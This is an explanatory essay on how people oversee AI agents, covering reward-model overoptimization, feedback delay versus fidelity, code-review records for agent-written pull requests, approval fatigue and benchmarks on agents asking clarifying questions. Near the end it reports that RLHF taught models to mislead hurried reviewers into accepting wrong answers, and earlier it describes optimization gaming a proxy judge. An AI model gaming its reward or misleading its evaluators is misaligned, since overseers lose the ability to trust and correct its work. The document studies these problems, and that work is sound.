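Experiments on language models have shown a similar rise and fall. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers in place of those people, so it is a proxy in the sense used here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when a language model is optimized more and more strongly to score well with a reward model.

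Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used those to select better answers or train the language model to produce them, and scored the results with the gold model. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

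They measured how far this selection moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones, using:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The gold model's score then followed a simple curve:

score = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the small model's mistakes reduce it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues found this formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on new results with 60,000.

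We can see where the peak falls by setting α to 1 and comparing a better judge (β = 0.25) with a worse one (β = 0.5). These values are only illustrative.

| Answers to choose from | True score with the better judge | True score with the worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 147 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

The better judge is most useful when choosing among about 147 answers, and the worse one when choosing among about six. With 147 answers, the worse judge's choices are no better than taking the first answer every time. If the clinic manager had a program pick the best of several booking pages, asking for more versions would help only up to a point, and a poor program would reach that point after far fewer versions.

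The experiment used models from the GPT-3 era, and its exact curve is now mainly of historical interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described some newer training methods well. These methods learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model, so they might have been expected to avoid the problem.

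Fresh feedback helps, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole process four times, collecting new judgements on the latest answers in each round. Overoptimisation tended to fall with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the judgements from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. Training that continued from an overoptimised model often failed to recover, and restarting from the original model was safer. A manager correcting an agent might likewise keep a record of old decisions and sometimes have the agent start a page again instead of patching it. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment used very small language models.

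The amount of feedback also limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as:

improvement ∝ √min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from, and K is the square of d, the distance in the earlier formula. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further optimisation brings no more improvement. Because of the logarithm, extra feedback helps little. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible improvement by only about 40%.

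They tested the dependence on M over that range, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. The formula fitted well, although for the smallest reward models they could not tell from the data whether √(ln M) or ln M was correct. The proof of the limit also relies on strong assumptions, such as that the qualities of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve.

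The formula fitted nearly as well in one set of tests where random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons. Random mistakes partly cancel out when a judge learns from many examples. But a proxy who consistently misunderstands what patients need would repeat the same mistake, and more of that proxy's judgements would only reinforce it in the agent.

None of these experiments measured the gap between the simulated judge and real people. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this as their main limitation, since people may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. So the total loss of fidelity could be larger than any of these curves shows.

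### A slow customer or a quick proxy

Suppose an agent builds 12 increments in an eight-hour day and has a question whose answer affects everything it builds next. While it waits, it continues with its best guess, which is right 70% of the time. The customer answers after one working day and is right 95% of the time. A proxy answers after ten minutes and is right 80% of the time. If the answer is wrong, the agent builds on it until somebody discovers the mistake D working days later.

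With the customer, the agent builds 12 increments before the answer arrives, and 30% of the time these are wasted. That is an average of 3.6 increments. The customer's answer is wrong 5% of the time, which wastes another 0.05 × 12 × D:

waste with the customer = 3.6 + 0.6D

With the proxy, the agent builds only a quarter of an increment while it waits, so a wrong guess wastes an average of 0.075. But the answer is wrong 20% of the time:

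waste with the proxy = 0.075 + 2.4D

The two are equal when D is 1.96 days. The proxy wastes less work only if people discover wrong answers within about two days.

| Time to discover a wrong answer | Average waste with the customer | Average waste with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.2 increments | 2.5 increments |
| 2 days | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 days | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| 10 days | 9.6 | 24.1 |

The build rate has no effect on the two-day limit. An agent twice as fast would waste twice as much in every cell of the table, so a wrong choice would cost more, but the same judge would win. The limit depends instead on the difference in delay and the three error rates:

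break-even D = agent's error rate × difference in delay / (proxy's error rate − customer's error rate)

If the proxy is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to almost six days. If the agent's own guesses are right 85% of the time, the limit falls to about one day, because waiting for the customer does less harm. This agent also guesses better than the original proxy, so following the proxy's answer would make its work worse on average. As agents get better at guessing, a quick but mediocre proxy becomes less useful.

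The relevant measure is the average time to discovery, and a few mistakes that stay hidden for a long time can account for most of it. If people discover 90% of the proxy's wrong answers after one day and the other 10% after 30 days, the average is 3.9 days. The customer is then the better choice, even though people usually discover the proxy's mistakes the next day. A team that remembers only the typical mistakes would probably choose the proxy.

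How soon someone discovers a mistake depends on its kind. Receptionists would notice within a morning that the page had filled every urgent slot, but they might never hear from patients who gave up because the form required a mobile number. A proxy without authority may give an answer that a manager overturns the next day, while a proxy whose knowledge is out of date can mislead the team for months.

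The agent could also ask both, following the proxy's answer after ten minutes and switching to the customer's when it arrived a day later. A wrong answer from the proxy would then last at most a day, and the average waste would be about 2.4 + 0.6D for any D of at least a day. Asking both always wastes less than waiting for the customer alone, because the proxy is right more often than the agent's guess. It also wastes less than asking the proxy alone if mistakes take more than about 1.3 days to discover. But the customer still has to answer every question.

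A proxy who settles some questions completely can shorten the wait for the customer's answers to the rest. Suppose the customer can answer three questions a day and receives two. In the simplest queueing model, the mean delay is 1/(3 − 2), or one day. If the proxy takes half of the questions, the mean delay for the rest is 1/(3 − 1), or half a day. The proxy should get the questions whose wrong answers would show up quickly, such as where a button goes. Questions about which patients the page might exclude should go to the customer.

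The calculation treats all waste as equal and assumes that every later increment depends on the answer. If the agent can do unrelated work for a day, waiting loses much less time and the case for asking the customer gets stronger. If the agent stops until the answer arrives, it wastes no work on a wrong guess, but the clinic gets its booking system a day later. Counting wasted increments also leaves out harm to users, since a booking page that turns away patients for a month may waste only an hour of the agent's work.

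## Records from deployed coding agents

Simulations of teams that use AI rely on guesses about how much more developers will produce and how their reviewers will cope. Records from real teams can replace some of those guesses. The most detailed records come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses.

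In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the coding tools and set no limit on their use. It gave the researchers its tool logs and the history of its code repositories, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

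The company reached its goal in the tenth month. In April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

### Comparing developers with themselves

Early adopters of AI had produced far more pull requests than their coworkers before they adopted it, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This is a difference-in-differences design, called "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times.

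Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose use does not change go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rises by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.2, so the method's estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

The researchers did this for all developers at once with a regression:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if the developer uses AI that month, otherwise 0) + error

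The estimate for β was 0.20, and e^0.20 is about 1.22, so using AI was associated with 22% more pull requests. Output kept rising as people used the tools more. When the researchers added a term for the AI-written code each developer had accumulated, they found an initial rise of about 12% and a total gain of 1.46x at the level of use in April 2026.

Output per developer rose by more than that, 2.09 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers in the same months, and the method can't separate the possible effects of better models, automated reviewers and factors unrelated to AI. AI's contribution is therefore uncertain even at this one company. The average gain was only 14% and 18% in two stricter estimates that never use existing AI users as the comparison group, and neither was significant at the 5% level.

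The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before people adopted AI, which supports this, but some developers may have changed how they worked in the month they started using it. They don't seem to have split the same work into more pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

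### Fewer comments from people

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Over the same period, review changed like this:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review, containing a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
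| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests that received substantive review rose even though the percentage fell. For every 100 pull requests the company once had, it now had 310, and the number substantively reviewed went from 39 to about 65, a rise of two thirds. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about as many pull requests as before. A direct count by He and colleagues gave the same result. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while that reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

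Pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The calculation is rough because the percentages and the volume may not start from the same month. Still, it suggests that people kept commenting on about as many pull requests as they had time for, and that they approved the additional ones without comment or left them to programs. The queueing models would predict this for reviewers with no time to spare.

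A single short comment is enough for a review to count as "substantive", so the label overstates how thorough some of these reviews were. A reviewer who approved silently, however, may have read every line and found nothing to say. Half of all pull requests at this company already got silent approval when people still wrote most of the code.

The comparison of developers before and after adoption doesn't cover these review figures, because automated review reached everyone at about the same time, whether or not they used AI themselves, and so there was no comparison group. The company might have introduced automated review anyway. But output tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the company would have needed some way to spend less human time on each change.

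Human review declined for AI-written and other pull requests alike. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. After the target was announced, AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more comments, though they went through no more rounds of revision. By the end, however, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, which left few others for comparison.

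At the peak in 2025, a tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. This figure then recovered, but the same measure for pull requests with a substantive human review peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. He and colleagues concluded that the company had kept pace by sending work around human reviewers, who were no faster than before. Some of the remaining delay may be because easy changes now skip human review. The changes that still get it would then be harder on average and take longer even if reviewers worked at their old speed.

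### Reverts and follow-up fixes

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests as review decreased. Authors were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier overall rather than especially busy with repairs.

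The result is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts should have jumped if the lost human reviews had been stopping many serious defects. He et al. interpret it the same way, but give several reasons why they could have missed slower or less visible harm.

The share of changes that are reverted can fall even as the number of reverts rises, if total changes grow faster. Suppose a team used to revert 3 of 100 changes and now, in the same amount of time, reverts 8 of 310. The share falls from 3% to 2.6%, but users meet more than twice as many bad changes. At the company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

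Both measures also depend on someone noticing the problem soon. The researchers looked for fixes within 7 and 14 days, but code that is hard to maintain may slow people down a year later. They had no records of incidents, customers' bug reports or releases. They counted only later fixes by the same author in the same repository, so they would have missed a repair by a colleague, and they had no data on which files each fix changed. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes.

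AI-labelled pull requests were also about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This result is less favourable to AI than it looks, because it describes how often people label a revert as AI-written, not how often they had to undo AI's changes.

The growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as they would have without AI, compared with 2.1 times as many for new features. AI may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs, or it may have introduced new bugs that then needed fixing. Telling which would require the company's issue tracker, which the researchers did not have.

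Even a complete record of defects would miss sound features that nobody uses, because people rarely revert them.

### AI-written pull requests on GitHub

Public projects give a broader view, though with less detail about each developer. Several studies use AIDev, a collection of more than 900,000 pull requests from GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, where they noted a growing imbalance between what agents submitted and what people could review. They found automated reviewers on 20.1% of agents' pull requests and 10.0% of people's.

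*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and only 16% had any visible human participation.

These numbers alone don't show that people pay less attention to agents' work, because projects differ in how much they review any work. When Duma and colleagues compared pull requests within the same projects, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. Of all pull requests, reviewed or not, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' and 30.8% of people's. The 61% figure is therefore much less alarming once the comparison is made within projects.

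People did participate differently in reviews of agents' work. They were the only reviewers on 8% of agents' reviewed pull requests, compared with 25% of people's. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's work. Such an instruction resembles a customer's correction, but a person can give it after reading an error message, without judging the change itself.

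The count of human participation may also be too low or too high. Duma and colleagues treated a silent approval as no review because they could not distinguish it from neglect, but they counted "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as direct human review.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added 174,567 pull requests by people working without a labelled agent, taken from the same projects and period. They separated pull requests that an agent had opened through its own account from those that a person had opened after working with an agent. The counts for merged pull requests come to:

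| Who opened it | Merged | No comment or review from another person | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.4 days |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79% | 0.4 days |
| A person alone | 140,042 | 20% | 3.1 days |

The gap between the 1.7% and the 79% probably reflects where people give the agent instructions, and both figures could come from people who supervise equally well. When an agent opens a pull request itself, the person who asked for the work has to comment on the pull request to direct the agent, and so counts as a second person there. Someone who runs the agent on their own computer can read every line, ask for ten corrections and then open the pull request under their own name, without leaving any public record of that supervision.

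For people with no previous code in the project, the share without feedback from anyone else was higher still. The paper's abstract gives about 80%, but the counts in its table give 87%. Their pull requests took an average of about four hours to merge. When such people worked without an agent, 23% of their merged pull requests got no outside feedback, and merging took 3.7 days. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues suspected that many of the changes made with agents were easy, but they did not check. They also counted previous work only up to the first agent's arrival and did not link different usernames belonging to one person, so some of the apparent newcomers may have been regular developers.

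Projects seem to choose which agent work to leave unreviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code, and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. The researchers infer that projects review less when they perceive less risk. This is sensible if they judge the risk well, but a weak test written by an agent can make its next bug fix look safer than it is.

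Other counts suggest more human effort on agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents merged faster on average than people's, but those from four of the five drew more comments. The researchers attribute this to people giving more complex tasks to those four agents and simpler ones to the fifth, Codex. Comment totals also measure human effort poorly unless they exclude automated reviewers, since agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in Duma and colleagues' data.

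*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares human and agent reviewers across 278,790 review conversations. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code. Between 85% and 87% of agent-started reviews ended after the agent's first comment. Code authors adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions, a significantly larger share than of agents' suggestions. Figures on review coverage, such as the 84% and 68% at the company He and colleagues studied, therefore shouldn't count an automated review as equal to a human one. Code authors may have ignored agents' suggestions because many were wrong, or because ignoring a program is less awkward than ignoring a colleague.

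### Approvals, interruptions and questions

A pull request records only the end of the work. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, based on sessions with its own coding agent, shows some of what people did before that point. Anthropic sells the agent, and a language model did most of the classifying, so the study deserves less trust than an independent one. But nobody outside such a company can see these sessions in large numbers.

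By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. One reason is "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. A person who approves everything by reflex provides little more oversight than one who has turned the prompts off.

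Experienced users, however, interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work) compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching the whole and stepping in when needed. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Anthropic also compared different people at each stage, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Following the same people over time, as He and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

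People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. This probably understates how often people change their minds, because someone who sees a finished page and wants something different will write a new instruction, which doesn't count as an interruption.

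The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging because Beck wanted programmers to ask the customer instead of guessing. But the log contains only the questions the agent asked. If the agent builds a booking page and assumes without asking that every appointment lasts fifteen minutes, the count doesn't include that guess. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

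Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none and almost never missed real involvement. The main reason for the gap may be that complex tasks, such as building a compiler, take too many steps for anyone to approve each one. People may also check some of these agents' work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

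### Programs that approve

Automated reviewers started by commenting on pull requests and have begun to approve them. The company in He and colleagues' study began automatically approving some pull requests towards the end of the study period. Since September 2026, an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can count towards the approvals a project requires before merging (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files.

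*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's own review agents, which leave approval to people. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% once the agents ran on nearly all of them. That figure appears to include comments written by the agents, so it could have risen even if people commented less. It is therefore not comparable with the fall from 39% to 21% in He and colleagues' data, which counted only comments written by people.

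Having a person read every code change is no longer practical at Anthropic. According to *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours a day, the full working day of more than 300 people.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team now tries to find the least human review time that does not raise reverts or incidents. Counting both is better than counting reverts alone, but the objective is still incomplete in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled. If a reviewer occasionally asked whether anybody needed a feature, the team could stop spending time on that question without raising either number.

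### Merged or wanted

Almost none of these code review records include a customer's verdict. Open-source projects come closest, because the person who merges a change often also decides what the project should become. In Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues' data, maintainers merged only 55% of the pull requests that agents had opened through their own accounts. But a rejection alone doesn't show whether the code was bad, the change duplicated another or the maintainer didn't want what it added. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that reading the discussions can recover some explicit reasons for such decisions, but the records can't explain a decision if nobody wrote the reason down.

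Inside a company, the reviewer is usually another developer, so a merge is even weaker evidence of acceptance. He et al. could count feature pull requests but could not see whether the features had reached customers or been used. The count of merged pull requests would be the same whether the company's customers had got twice as much of what they needed or had been paying for features they never opened.

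A company could record acceptance fairly easily by asking whoever requested each change to try the result and mark it as wanted, wanted with changes, or not wanted, then asking again after a month of use. The clinic manager could do this on a sheet of paper, with a column for the receptionists, whose opinions of the booking page aren't recorded in any repository.

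## Experiments on questions, hurried reviewers and simulated users

Anthropic's logs record the questions its agent asked, but not the ones it should have asked. Researchers can count both in an experiment, because they choose what to leave out of the instructions. They usually take a task that agents can do with full instructions, remove some details, and give those details to a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who wants the work done.

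### How much an answer recovers

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 reports of problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works, and had a model rewrite every report as a vague summary. Six models then tried to fix the problems under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a compulsory conversation with a simulated user who had the full report.

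With the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. These ratios overstate how useful the answers were, because the models could solve some problems from the summary alone. For example, a model that solves 60 problems with the full report, 40 with the summary and 50 with the conversation has a ratio of 83%, but the answers closed only half of the gap between the summary and the full report.

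Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Each job had paid at least $4,000. An agent could question a simulated client for as long as it liked, but had to stop before it started building. For two of the nine models, the researchers also measured success with no questions and with complete requirements from the start:

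| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions closed 62% of the gap for Luna and 52% for GLM. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

The scores without questions are very low partly because the tests require a program to start in the expected way and produce output in the expected form, and the agent may have to learn these details from the client. A real client would probably accept a program that starts with a different command, so asking questions may help less in practice than it did in the tests, where scores rose from 6% to 49%.

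Agents usually understood the answers they got. When the researchers quizzed the models after the conversation, the models gave wrong answers about only 3 to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

In the real conversations behind the benchmark's tasks, 69% of the requirements that clients left out of their first request but mentioned later came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31% came later, some perhaps because the client had seen part of the work by then. The benchmark doesn't capture requirements that emerge this way, since its simulated client had the final list from the beginning. Beck wanted a customer on the team largely because real customers have no such list.

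An agent that learns more of the requirements does not necessarily build better software. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), which has agents build whole projects from vague descriptions, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the hidden constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored one point lower overall. The best of the six models scored 38.2%.

### Knowing when to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made the conversation compulsory because the models rarely started one themselves. In a separate test, each agent received either a full report or a vague summary and could choose whether to ask questions. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the vague summaries. Strong encouragement reduced this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the instructions.

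Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents can judge when to ask for missing information, using 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, human annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent needed. When given all the information, four models passed between 67% and 91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask for it, they passed between 1% and 39%.

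The drop is so large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps will resolve all four only 13% of the time, if the chances are independent. The share of gaps that the agents asked about is a fairer measure, and it ranged from 14% to 61% on the database tasks and from 24% to 36% on the programming tasks. Even for the most precise model, over 40% of questions had nothing to do with any gap.

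These models date from early 2026, and newer ones do somewhat better. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated people, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Some questions in the second group were reasonable, since agents often asked for confirmation when the user had told them to check before acting.

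A busy customer might prefer to answer every question before work begins, but an agent may not discover some of its questions until it has started. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to rely on the task description. Similarly, the clinic manager's agent might discover only halfway through the work that two doctors share a room on Thursdays, and by then the manager may be busy with something else.

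### What a question costs

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tried telling an agent how busy its user was. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 trials with incomplete instructions. Without questions, it completed an average of 39.3% of the checkpoints in a task. Questions raised this by different amounts:

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
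| Very busy; interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 62 questions beyond the 124 asked of the busy user added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. An agent that believes its user is busy therefore saves the user some attention but also leaves out useful questions.

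Not all questions take the same effort. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave each question a cost:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model rated reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for instance, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of judgements. Avoidable questions accounted for most of this result, while question length was a poor predictor of which conversation they found more tiring.

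The researchers then limited how many questions eight models could ask in customer-service tasks. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.8 questions per session and scored 49.4 out of 100 on task completion.

| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

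Zhang and colleagues also report that the limits preserved 86 to 94% of the total reward. These percentages look better than those in the last column because the total includes about 35 points that the agents could earn without asking anything. The best trade-off depends on how much the person values uninterrupted time.

Better models can reduce the burden of answering questions, even with no limit on how many they may ask. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

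Training can also help an agent choose its questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) rewarded a small model for asking about information that mattered to the task and that the user could realistically provide. It matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Users can usually report the address in an error message, but not what went wrong inside the program. Similarly, the clinic manager can describe what a receptionist saw when a booking failed, but probably can't explain why.

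These measures miss the kind of question that took up most of the XP customers' time. Zhang and colleagues' formula would give "May patients cancel on the day?" almost the lowest possible cost, because the question is short, clear and impossible for the agent to look up. But the manager might have to settle a disagreement between three doctors before answering it.

### Late answers and busy people

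In most of these experiments, the simulated user answers at once, already knows the right answer and has nothing else to do. None of the on-site customers that Martin and colleagues interviewed matched this. The experiments can show whether an agent notices that it needs help and uses the help well, but they do not account for the shortage of customer time. Agents that ask many questions therefore look better than they would with a busy person.

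Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of a task's instructions, stopped the agent from asking about it, and varied when in the run they supplied it. In one set of tasks, the missing part was what the agent was supposed to produce. With full instructions, the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts 80% of the time, and without the missing part, 40% of the time. When it received the missing part after 10% of the run, the rate was 78%. After 30% it was 50%, and after 70% it was 39%, no better than never receiving it.

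These runs took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. A few actions later, an answer about the purpose of the work had lost most of its value. If a customer takes even an hour to reply, a fast agent that carries on without an answer may already have finished.

Other kinds of information stayed useful for longer. An answer about which data to use brought a modest improvement until about halfway through the run. In code repair, agents that learned about a missing rule 90% of the way through the run succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is more harmful than no answer. Some of these comparisons rest on only a few tasks, so the order of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

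*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to modelling the shortage itself. In its model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent waiting for an answer can do work that doesn't depend on it or search old records for it. If the agent finds the answer, it withdraws the question.

The simulations compared several rules for deciding which agent should search, ask or work. One rule never searches and asks the person about the most urgent task first. In 864 simulated cases, this rule's combined penalty for delay, searches and interruptions was 6.3% higher than the best possible plan's when the person was always available, but 60.1% higher when the person was available a quarter of the time.

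The researchers also had language models carry out small purchasing tasks under these rules, with four agents sharing a scripted person. When searches were expensive, always asking had an average cost of 13.4 if the person was constantly available and 46.6 if the person was rarely available. A rule that accounted for how each question delayed the other agents reduced the second figure to 40.3, avoiding about a fifth of the extra cost of limited availability. This estimate is rough because each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and results depended heavily on when the person happened to be available.

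The better rule made agents search more, even when a search wasn't worthwhile for the agent doing it. This helped because each successful search left the person free to answer another agent. A clinic manager with four agents could apply a simple version by having them check the clinic's written policies before they ask. But the model covers only feedback delay and not fidelity, because it assumes that the records and the person are always right and that agents never proceed on a guess.

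### Hurried reviewers

An agent that gets its questions answered still needs somebody to judge the result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this judgment under time pressure by giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.

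RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody set out to train the models to mislead, but they were trained to win approval from hurried people, which is an imperfect measure of correctness. The effect resembled overoptimising against a reward model. The models are now old, but people still judge much AI work in a few minutes.

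A more recent experiment, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), examined how the questions an agent asks beforehand affect people's review of its plans. In the study, 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Each person judged three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. Before seeing each plan, half of the people answered two questions about their preferences, which the plan then followed.

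| | No questions | After answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was sensible, because people have fewer reasons to ask for changes when a plan follows their preferences. People who had answered questions did name the planted mistake less often, in 30% of flawed plans compared with 38%, but this difference could be due to chance.

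The stronger evidence comes from comparing mistakes within the group that answered questions. Some mistakes were in a part of the plan that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then respect that choice but miss the installation deadline. People accepted 60% of the plans with these mistakes and named the mistake in 23%. When the mistake was elsewhere, they accepted 43% and named it in 37%. Discussing a topic with the assistant seems to make people less likely to check how it handled that topic.

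The questions improve the work but may also weaken the review, so asking more of them may not make supervision easier. The clinic manager who has just explained the rules for urgent appointments should perhaps test those rules first, since that is where the manager is most likely to assume the agent understood. However, the participants were judging imaginary purchases and might have read more carefully before signing a real lease.

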